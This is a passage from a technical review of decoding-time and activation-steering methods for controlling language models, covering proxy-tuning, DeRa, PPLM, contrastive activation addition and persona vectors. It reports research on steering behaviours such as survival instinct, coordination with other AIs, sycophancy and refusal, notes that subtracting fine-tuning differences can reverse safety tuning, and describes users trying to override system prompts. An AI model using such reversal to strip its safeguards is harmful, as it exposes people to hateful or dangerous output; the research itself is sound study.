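Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models, with up to 180 billion parameters, on everyday requests and on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Combining a large pretrained model with small-scale fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. The opposite combination, a small pretrained model with large-scale fine-tuning, mainly improved helpfulness. This supports the common view that factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

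The accuracy scores came from GPT-4 and are noisy. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

They also fine-tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added a weighted mix of the two differences. Changing the weight moved the system smoothly from one goal towards the other. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with one of 70 billion improved the trade-off without further training.

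### Proxy-tuning

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues applied the formula to standard benchmarks. The paper presents its method, proxy-tuning, as an application of DExperts, whose first author was also Alisa Liu. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, and the anti-expert was the pretrained model of the same size. Together they steered pretrained Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

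| Test (%) | 70B pretrained | 7B Chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

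On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained and Chat versions at 70 billion parameters, and 91% at 13 billion. These averages are less impressive than they sound, because the 7-billion-parameter Chat model on its own closes about 76% of the gap at 70 billion by the same calculation. It does so because most of the gap comes from whether a model answers the question at all. In mathematics, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

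On the misleading questions, the proxy-tuned model did better than the directly tuned one. At 70 billion parameters, 92.3% of its open-ended answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the Chat model, though slightly fewer were informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that decoding-time control preserves. The two systems may also differ in how readily they challenge a question. As Liu and colleagues increased α, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative ones peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning makes a model decline to answer more often.

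They also tried using the method to update the news knowledge of GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. They trained the small expert on articles retrieved for the test questions themselves, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert alone scored only 37.2%. However, a realistic expert would have to learn from general news without knowing the questions in advance.

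*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses of differences in logits. In one, δ-unlearning, researchers train small models to unlearn certain information and apply the resulting change in logits to a larger model.

### How many tokens does fine-tuning change?

Proxy-tuning works partly because a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version make the same prediction for most tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured this on 1,000 prompts in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They generated responses with a fine-tuned model, always taking its most likely token, then checked how the pretrained model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the pretrained model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three.

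The tokens that differed most were often words that set the answer's tone or structure, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The differences were larger near the start of the response. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant. They supported this by giving pretrained models a system prompt and three carefully styled examples, which matched or beat fine-tuning for some strong models in their evaluation.

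Later work found similar patterns. Proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 13.5% of positions in mathematics and 24.6% in responses to hateful prompts. In mathematical solutions, it changed probabilities more to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, than to the right, where only one answer is correct. *Nudging* (2024) found that pretrained and fine-tuned models disagree more often at positions where the pretrained model is uncertain. Its method inserts tokens from an aligned model at those positions and lets the pretrained model generate the rest.

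These percentages are weaker evidence that alignment is superficial than they seem, because Lin and colleagues measured agreement on text that the fine-tuned model had written. A pretrained model can easily continue "Thank you for asking! The" with a good answer, but it might never have started that way. On its own, it may repeat the question or invent new ones. Liu and colleagues found that applying proxy-tuning to only the first few tokens had limited success, because the pretrained model tended to fall back into repeating itself endlessly.

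Counting tokens also treats them as equally important. A refusal and a set of instructions for a crime may diverge at a single word, "cannot", after which both continue predictably. In proxy-tuning's toxicity test on a 13-billion-parameter model, changing about a quarter of the top token choices reduced toxic continuations from about 70% to almost none.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a lot even if it changes few tokens. The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved far more mathematics problems than the proxy-tuned one, so tuning at full size gave it something that the difference between the small models' predictions lacked. Lin and colleagues studied models from 2023, before developers trained models extensively to reason through long problems, so their percentages may not apply to models trained that way.

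### Adjusting alignment after training

Choosing β normally means training several models and comparing them. A different team, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to try other values with a single fine-tuned model. Their method, DeRa, combines its logits with those of the model from before preference training:

$$\text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{before}} + \lambda(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})\big)$$

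This is the DExperts formula with one model as both base model and anti-expert. Setting λ to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. For complete responses, any other value gives exactly the tilted distribution for a penalty of β/λ.

The earlier film example confirms this. With β = 1, the probability of the cheerful review was multiplied by 2.32, from 0.10 to 0.232, and that of the plain review by 0.853. Squaring both factors, as λ = 2 requires, and normalising gives the cheerful review a probability of 0.45, the same value as in the table for β = 0.5.

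DeRa works token by token, which only approximates this result. To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained separate summarisation models with different penalties and had PaLM 2 judge the summaries. DeRa's win rates were close to those of the retrained models, even at some values of λ above 1. The gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ increased on another measure, which checked whether the models gave higher probability to summaries that people preferred.

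They also used DeRa to choose a new penalty strength, β, for the chat model Zephyr-7B. The results suggested that doubling β would only slightly reduce conversation quality and might preserve mathematical ability. When they retrained the model with the doubled β, it scored 7.23 out of 10 in conversation, against 7.37 for the original, and did better in mathematics.

Large values of λ cause the familiar loss of fluency. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its words ran together. When the task was to rewrite arguments without adding claims, increasing λ moderately stopped the model from inventing claims, but increasing it further made the model copy the arguments word for word.

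Extrapolation beyond λ = 1 could also help testers find rare side effects of training. Suppose training has accidentally raised the probability of a disturbing token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers would need about a thousand samples, on average, to see it once. At λ = 2 the factor of 100 applies twice, so the probability rises to about 9% after normalization, and testers would need only about eleven samples. Extrapolation also exaggerates harmless differences and random errors, so testers would still have to check that the model shows the behaviour at λ = 1. It also can't reveal a fault that was equally present before training.

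### Contrasting weak and strong models

Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts the log-probabilities of a small model from those of a large one. The idea is that both models share bad habits such as repetition, while the large model's advantages are concentrated in the difference. The proxy-tuning formula contains the same subtraction when its terms are regrouped:

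$$z_{\text{small tuned}} + (z_{\text{large pretrained}} - z_{\text{small pretrained}})$$

Read this way, proxy-tuning gives a small assistant the benefit of larger-scale pretraining.

Subtraction works badly when the next token is obvious. If both models give that token a probability of 0.99, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, but a nonsensical token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 has a ratio of 100. Contrastive decoding therefore considers only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest token probability.

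The contrast can also come from giving one model two different prompts. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) collected responses that a reward model scored very high or very low. They asked a stronger language model to write one instruction that encourages the good responses and another that encourages the bad ones. During generation, they divided the probabilities under the first instruction by those under the second. For the small model Phi-2, this raised the helpfulness score from 1.43 to 1.76 on one dataset and, with a separate pair of instructions, the harmlessness score from −0.53 to −0.20. The reward models that selected the examples are part of the same set-up that produced the scores, so the improvement may partly reflect those models' preferences.

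### Alignment-aware decoding

The probabilities of a model trained with DPO still depend partly on those of the model it started from. In the film example with β = 1, the plain review remained more than three times as likely as the cheerful one, even though the cheerful one had the higher reward. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) remove this influence by choosing the token with the highest ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before. They consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Within that set, the rule chooses the same token as DeRa would with an unlimited λ.

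The method achieved higher average reward than ordinary decoding, best-of-2 and a version of emulated fine-tuning in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, though it used only a tenth of the preference data for training. In a further test, it achieved higher reward than best-of-50 on two of three datasets. GPT-4-turbo rated its responses better than those from greedy decoding of a 13-billion-parameter open model in 75.2% of comparisons.

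Human raters also favoured it, but less decisively. They preferred it to greedy decoding of the DPO model 58.7% of the time and to emulated fine-tuning 70.8% of the time. The 502 judgements were spread across four comparisons, or about 125 each if evenly divided, so the first result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The choice of model to subtract matters a lot. On one dataset, Berdoz and colleagues got a reward of 5.90 by subtracting the model from before DPO, but only 2.79 by subtracting a smaller, general-purpose assistant. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO. In theory every fine-tuned model implies a reward, so the ratio should work for these models too, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the ratio is a useful guide at each token.

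Berdoz and colleagues also used the method to produce training data. They treated its responses as preferred and ordinary samples as rejected, then ran DPO again. The new model performed nearly as well as one trained on ten times as much of the original preference data, and it could use ordinary decoding.

### Vocabulary, cost and missing skills

The models must normally share a vocabulary, because the formula adds their scores token by token. If token 500 is "good" in one model and "comma" in another, the sum is meaningless. The GPT-3.5 test considered only the answers A to D, which both models could score. Inserting text from another model, as *Nudging* does, doesn't require a shared vocabulary because the models' scores are never added.

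Every additional model also needs memory and computation. DExperts took 2 to 3.5 times as long as GPT-2 alone but was still far faster than PPLM. Proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as the tuned model at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, where the small models account for less of the computation. Running the three models in parallel removed most of the delay but needed three GPUs instead of one.

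Mitchell and colleagues also sped up generation by having the small fine-tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two models then check all at once. Because the small model usually drafts the same tokens that the full combination would produce, this made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the text.

Adding and subtracting the predictions of small models does not provide skills that the small models lack. When proxy-tuning used a 7-billion-parameter coding model as its expert, the steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7% of one set of programming problems, with ten attempts allowed at each. The small expert alone solved 68.9%, and a directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 89.2%. On a second set, the steered model solved 50.6%, fewer than the small expert's 53.6%. Here the larger model's general pretraining added little, and the difference between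 the two small models reflected only what a small model had learned from training on code.

A negative α reverses the sum and steers towards the anti-expert, and Liu and colleagues warned in 2021 that people could use a detoxification method to generate hateful text. Preference fine-tuning carries the same risk, because anyone who can run both the original and the fine-tuned model can subtract the difference in their predictions as easily as add it.

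## Changing a model's hidden states

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts adjust the base model's next-token scores after the model has calculated them. PPLM intervenes earlier, changing the hidden states from which the model calculates those scores. Activation steering also changes the hidden states, but it replaces most of PPLM's procedure with a single step, adding a vector to them.

### How PPLM generates a token

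For every token in a text, each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how much weight each earlier token gets, then combines the values in those proportions. The program stores the keys and values to avoid recalculating them. Earlier text affects later predictions only through these stored numbers, so Dathathri and colleagues chose to change them.

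PPLM goes through five steps for each new token:

1. The model runs forward and predicts the next token.
2. An attribute model scores the result. For a topic, the score is the logarithm of the total probability of all the words on that topic's list. For sentiment, a linear classifier reads the average of the model's final hidden states.
3. The program works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each stored key and value.
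4. It moves the keys and values a short way in the direction that raises the score, while the KL penalty pulls towards the original prediction. It usually makes 3 to 10 such updates.
5. The model runs forward with the changed keys and values, and the program draws a token from the new prediction.

If *H* stands for the stored keys and values and Δ*H* for the change to them, which starts at zero, each update without the KL penalty is

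$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here α is the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the length of each step. With γ = 1, every step has the same length.

Raising the probability of the words on a list this way also makes related words more likely. In one text on science, the model wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", its first word from the list.

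### The topic experiment

Dathathri and colleagues used each version of their system to generate 420 texts across seven topics and 20 openings. Human judges compared the texts in pairs and decided whether one, both or neither was on topic.

| System | Texts on topic |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 11.1% |
| Reranking: best of several GPT-2 texts | 15.8% |
| Hidden-state updates | 46.9% |
| Hidden-state updates and reranking | 51.7% |
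| Weighted decoding | 35.7% |
| CTRL | 50.0% |

"Plug and Play Language Models" (PPLM) concluded that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output. The gap between PPLM and weighted decoding is a little smaller than the table suggests, because the judges rated weighted decoding in a separate comparison, where full PPLM scored 47.8%.

The conclusion holds for this experiment but not much beyond it. Reranking can only choose among the texts that GPT-2 writes, and few of those were on topic. GPT-2 writes positive and negative text more often than on-topic text. In the sentiment experiment, reranking alone raised accuracy from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly more than the 39.6% reached with hidden-state updates alone.

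The reweighting they tested was also weak, because a word list can directly raise the probability of only the words on it. GeDi and DExperts use trained language models to reweight the whole vocabulary, and both later outperformed PPLM. The quality of the scorer probably matters at least as much as where the intervention happens.

PPLM's effect on toxicity varied a lot with the prompt. Given strings of text that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, GPT-2 wrote toxic text 63.6% of the time, and PPLM cut this to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the rate fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. In Liu and colleagues' much larger test of DExperts, PPLM made almost no difference to toxicity.

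### From a gradient to a fixed vector

PPLM is slow because it runs the model forwards and backwards several times for every token. Much of this work becomes unnecessary if a linear classifier reads the same hidden state that the program changes. Suppose the classifier gives the hidden state *h* a probability of σ(θ · *h*) of having the attribute, where θ is the classifier's list of weights. The gradient is then

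$$\nabla_h \ln \sigma(\theta \cdot h) = \big(1 - \sigma(\theta \cdot h)\big)\,\theta$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so the gradient points along θ whatever the text is. The program can therefore store this direction and add it at every token without a backward pass. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding a probe's weights to a hidden state is equivalent to one gradient step. PPLM couldn't reuse a stored direction, because its attribute models scored the results at the end of the network while its updates changed keys and values throughout it, which made the best direction depend on the text.

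Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) showed in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* that adding one fixed vector to a model's hidden states can make it write a particular sentence. They used gradient descent to find the vector, leaving the weights of their model, the smallest GPT-2, unchanged. When they added the vector in the sixth or seventh of the model's 12 layers, the model reproduced the target sentence almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases. When they added a vector just before the output layer, the score was only 6.72.

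The output layer is linear, so a constant vector added just before it changes each token's logit by a fixed amount at every step. This is weighted decoding with a fixed bonus for each word, and fixed bonuses can't put words in order. If the vector is added in the middle of the network instead, later layers combine it with the text so far, so the same vector can favour "the" at one position and "cat" at the next. Subramani and colleagues suggest that methods such as DExperts might therefore work better on hidden states. But DExperts recalculates its adjustment at every token, so it doesn't share the weakness of a constant vector at the output.

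They also made vectors for sentiment. They found the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. When they added 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland", the model wrote "tasty" instead of "bland". When they steered toward negative sentiment, "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same at a strength of 1, became repetitive text about bitterness at 1.5 and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

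### Subtracting averages

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* showed that a vector can be computed from the hidden states of two ordinary prompts, which avoids the work of finding one by gradient descent for every sentence. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second set of hidden states from the first at a chosen layer, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model reads the user's prompt. With this vector, the continuation of "I hate you because" changed from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's texts with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

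The effect on toxicity was much smaller. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for the model OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3. FUDGE scored 0.128 in the same table, but it was tested on GPT-2 Medium, so the scores don't show which method is better.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the hidden states at that letter and *N* is the number of pairs, the steering vector and its use are

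$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two cheerful film reviews give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two gloomy ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is the cheerful mean minus the gloomy mean, (3, 1).

The same vector can classify a text. Multiplying each state by the vector, number by number, and adding the products gives scores of 10 and 18 for the cheerful reviews and 5 and 3 for the gloomy ones, so a threshold of 9 separates them. A new text with the state (2, 1) scores 7 and counts as gloomy. Adding half the vector to its state gives (3.5, 1.5), which scores 12 and counts as cheerful.

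The example also shows a weakness, since a text that already scores 18 gets the same push of 5 as one that scores 3. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition for this, because the strength setting alone doesn't determine how strongly the steered model will show the behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on Llama 2 Chat. The table shows the average probability the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 new questions per behaviour. The system prompt was an instruction to show the behaviour.

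| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added | System prompt | Prompt and vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction by people | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Preferring quick rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
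| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Adding the vector beat the system prompt for four of the seven behaviours, and using both together usually worked best. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score, which it should have raised. The test also favoured the method because the vectors came from questions in the same format, so Panickssery and colleagues tried open-ended questions too. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea if the sycophancy vector was added and advised against it if the vector was subtracted.

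They also fine-tuned the smaller model on the same questions. For three of the seven behaviours, the vector could push the fine-tuned model further in both directions. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two GPUs, and making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

### Reading, writing and causes

Several parts of activation steering were already present in controllable generation. The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, as the step size does in PPLM, and setting either to zero gives back the original model. GeDi and DExperts contrasted wanted and unwanted text so that whatever the two had in common would cancel. Taking a difference of means does the same with hidden states. PPLM's sentiment classifier was a linear classifier on the language model's own hidden states.

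The later researchers added the linear representation hypothesis, which is the claim that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden states. PPLM didn't need this hypothesis because it used gradients to determine how to change the hidden states. If the hypothesis is right, a direction found on a few hundred examples should be useful for both recognising a concept and producing it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) accordingly divides the field into representation reading, which locates a concept in the hidden states, and representation control, which changes it.

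Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering mainly as a way to make AI systems more transparent, and they applied it to honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking. PPLM's developers had the much narrower aim of controlling the text, and didn't ask what the hidden states meant.

Even if a probe can read a concept from a model's hidden states, the model may not use that concept. The probe might tell true answers from false ones by something that accompanies truth, such as cautious wording. Steering can test whether the model uses the direction the probe found. If it does, pushing the hidden states along that direction should change the answers.

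Li and colleagues ran this test on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They also found a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. They took this as a sign that the model contains information about the truth that its answers don't reflect.

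During generation, they shifted only the heads with the most accurate probes. They measured the shift in standard deviations, so the same α meant a comparable shift in each head. This doubled the share of truthful answers, from 32.5% to 65.1%, for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

The result shows that the directions affect the answers, but they may not represent truth. A direction that made the model more cautious would also help on questions designed to elicit false answers. Li and colleagues did find a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. They also scored how informative each answer was, because a model can avoid saying anything false by answering "I have no comment." To judge how strongly to intervene, they measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on ordinary web text, which PPLM's penalty also limits.

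A causal test also needs a comparison with other directions, since adding any large enough vector to a model's hidden states will change its behaviour somehow. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, therefore compares each steering vector with ten random vectors at the same strength.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Most early steering papers tested a few behaviours chosen by their authors. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a larger comparison, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge in its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero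 on any of them makes the overall score zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT: trained changes to hidden states | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning* | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA: fine-tuning with few added parameters | 0.615 | – |
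| ReFT-r1: one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

\* Smaller model and 20 concepts only.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped to steer models by turning these features up and down, but here the features did worse than a simple difference of means.

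The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but the worst in the table for producing one. A direction that separates two kinds of text well can therefore work poorly for steering the model, which is evidence against any simple version of the idea that the same vector serves both purposes.

LoReFT did far better, even though it also changes hidden states and leaves the weights alone. Hidden states therefore seem to be a reasonable place to intervene, and the weakness lies in using directions that were not trained to produce good text. The task also favours prompting, since developers train these models to follow written instructions. Working a bridge into an unrelated answer is also an unusual task, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well these methods steer honesty or sycophancy.

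Some of the same researchers then trained better vectors by adapting SimPO, a preference-training method that uses no reference model (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*). An earlier attempt based on DPO had compared the steered model with the unsteered one, and its vectors scored only about 0.2. In ordinary preference fine-tuning, this comparison keeps the output close to normal text. Wu and colleagues argue that it holds a steered model back, because steering can aim for text that is very unlikely under the original model, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

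| Gemma model | Prompting | Preference-trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| 2 billion, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| 9 billion, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| 12 billion | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| 27 billion | 1.547 | 1.269 |

Prompting still did better everywhere except at one layer of the smallest model. Vectors did better at keeping something out of the text against a user's wishes. In a test of 20 rules, users tried to persuade the model to disobey its system prompt. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.734 with a vector and 0.275 with an instruction placed before the user's message. A model that follows instructions well also follows a user's instruction to ignore the system prompt, but the user can't turn off a vector this way.

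Results from steering with sparse autoencoders have partly recovered too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the features had been mislabelled. They relabelled them using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. The features then steered about as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

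Better prompting can also remove the apparent advantage of steering vectors. Kurzeja and a coauthor trained vectors that raised the TruthfulQA scores of Google's first Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10%. With the next version of Gemini 1.5, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the researchers ended the project.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to hallucinate, or "evil". *VSPO* (2026) traces them to activation addition and contrastive activation addition, and notes that researchers use them to monitor, prevent or reverse changes in a model's personality.

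To prevent fine-tuning from strengthening an unwanted trait, the developer adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it before the model is used. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has a trait at level 2 and the training data pull it towards level 10. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights enough to add 8 levels. If the vector already adds those 8 levels, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the trait returns to level 2 when the vector is removed.

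Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tried this while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Such training can make a model hallucinate more, since new facts and invented ones are equally unfamiliar to it. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during training reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of exam questions, hardly changed.

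But MMLU doesn't measure safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering during training changes how likely a model is to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination and compared the results without the vector to those with it at its greatest strength.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | With steering | Hallucination score with steering |
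|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and may have occurred partly because the hallucination data had weakened refusals in the first place. For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and went in different directions. On Llama, harmful requests succeeded more often on one benchmark (11.9% instead of 8.2%), while the model complied less on another.

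Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. They also steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be why the hallucination scores stayed so high. Still, the refusal results for hallucination are too large and consistent to dismiss, and neither MMLU nor the trait score would have revealed them.

### Steering in 2026

Differences of means remain a standard research tool. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) takes such a vector from a model fine-tuned to have an unsafe persona and adds it to the original, aligned model. Emulated fine-tuning also transfers the effect of training from one model to another, but it does so in the logits.

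*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that the directions belong to the model and aren't produced by the extraction method, because vectors taken from early in pretraining could often steer the finished chat model. The effect varied by trait on Apertus-8B, where early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept working, but vectors for "evil" from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version.

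Researchers still choose the steering strength by trial and error. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tries values up to 5,000 for a Gemma model but only up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose hidden states are smaller at the chosen layer. It selects the strength on half of the questions and tests on the other half, because choosing it on the test questions would inflate the results. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat replies, while developers increasingly use models as agents that call tools over many steps.

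The method requires access to a model's internals, which Pan and colleagues list as a drawback. That requirement still limits who can use it. A company can steer its own models, but its customers mostly have to rely on prompts.

More capable models may also become harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, cites Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024 that sometimes recovers from steering partway through an answer and returns to the original question. The post argues that safety plans shouldn't depend on steering continuing to work. The evidence is thin so far, and the post calls for better experiments on larger models.

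## How stronger control costs fluency and diversity

Each method described so far has a setting for its strength, such as the weight on a feature, the size of α or the length of a steering vector. Turning it up produces more of the attribute and, eventually, worse or more repetitive text. This happens because control moves probability towards text that the base model rarely generates.

### Why each further gain costs more

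Suppose a reward model scores the base model's texts, and the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the tilted distribution the scores follow the same curve, shifted upwards by σ²/β, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). Combining the two gives

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If scores are bell-shaped, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a divergence of 0.5, raising it by two requires 2, and raising it by three requires 4.5. The third step adds five times as much divergence as the first. Bell-shaped scores are one simple explanation for why reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, which Korbak and colleagues could not explain.

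A second formula shows what the divergence does to the text:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The left side measures how unlikely the new texts are, on average, under the base model. *H*(*q*) is the entropy of the new distribution, which measures how varied its texts are. If the divergence rises, the texts must become less likely under the base model, less varied, or both. The film example from earlier has only two reviews, a plain one with probability 0.9 and a cheerful one with probability 0.1.

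| Behaviour | Entropy | KL divergence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.58 | 1.99 |
| Always the cheerful review | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Mild control makes the output more varied here, because the two reviews become about equally common. Strong control then removes the variety.

Text that is unlikely under the base model can still be fluent, as a cheerful review can be. Whether fluency suffers depends on how a method produces such text. In weighted decoding, a large bonus overrides the context. A scorer without look-ahead corrects the text too late, and dividing an expert's probabilities by an anti-expert's magnifies errors on rare tokens. Large changes to hidden states can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Best-of-n avoids most of these problems because the base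 model writes every draft.

### The DExperts curve

Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off for DExperts by generating continuations of 1,000 neutral prompts at many values of α between −3.4 and 3.4. They plotted the share of positive text against perplexity and got a smooth curve. They chose α = ±3.2 for their experiments because the curve flattened there, so that a further loss of fluency bought less additional sentiment. The full test on neutral prompts gave these results:

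| | Positive continuations | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 29.3 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, α = 3.2 | 94.5% | 45.8 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, α = −3.2 | 3.8% | 45.9 | 0.84 |

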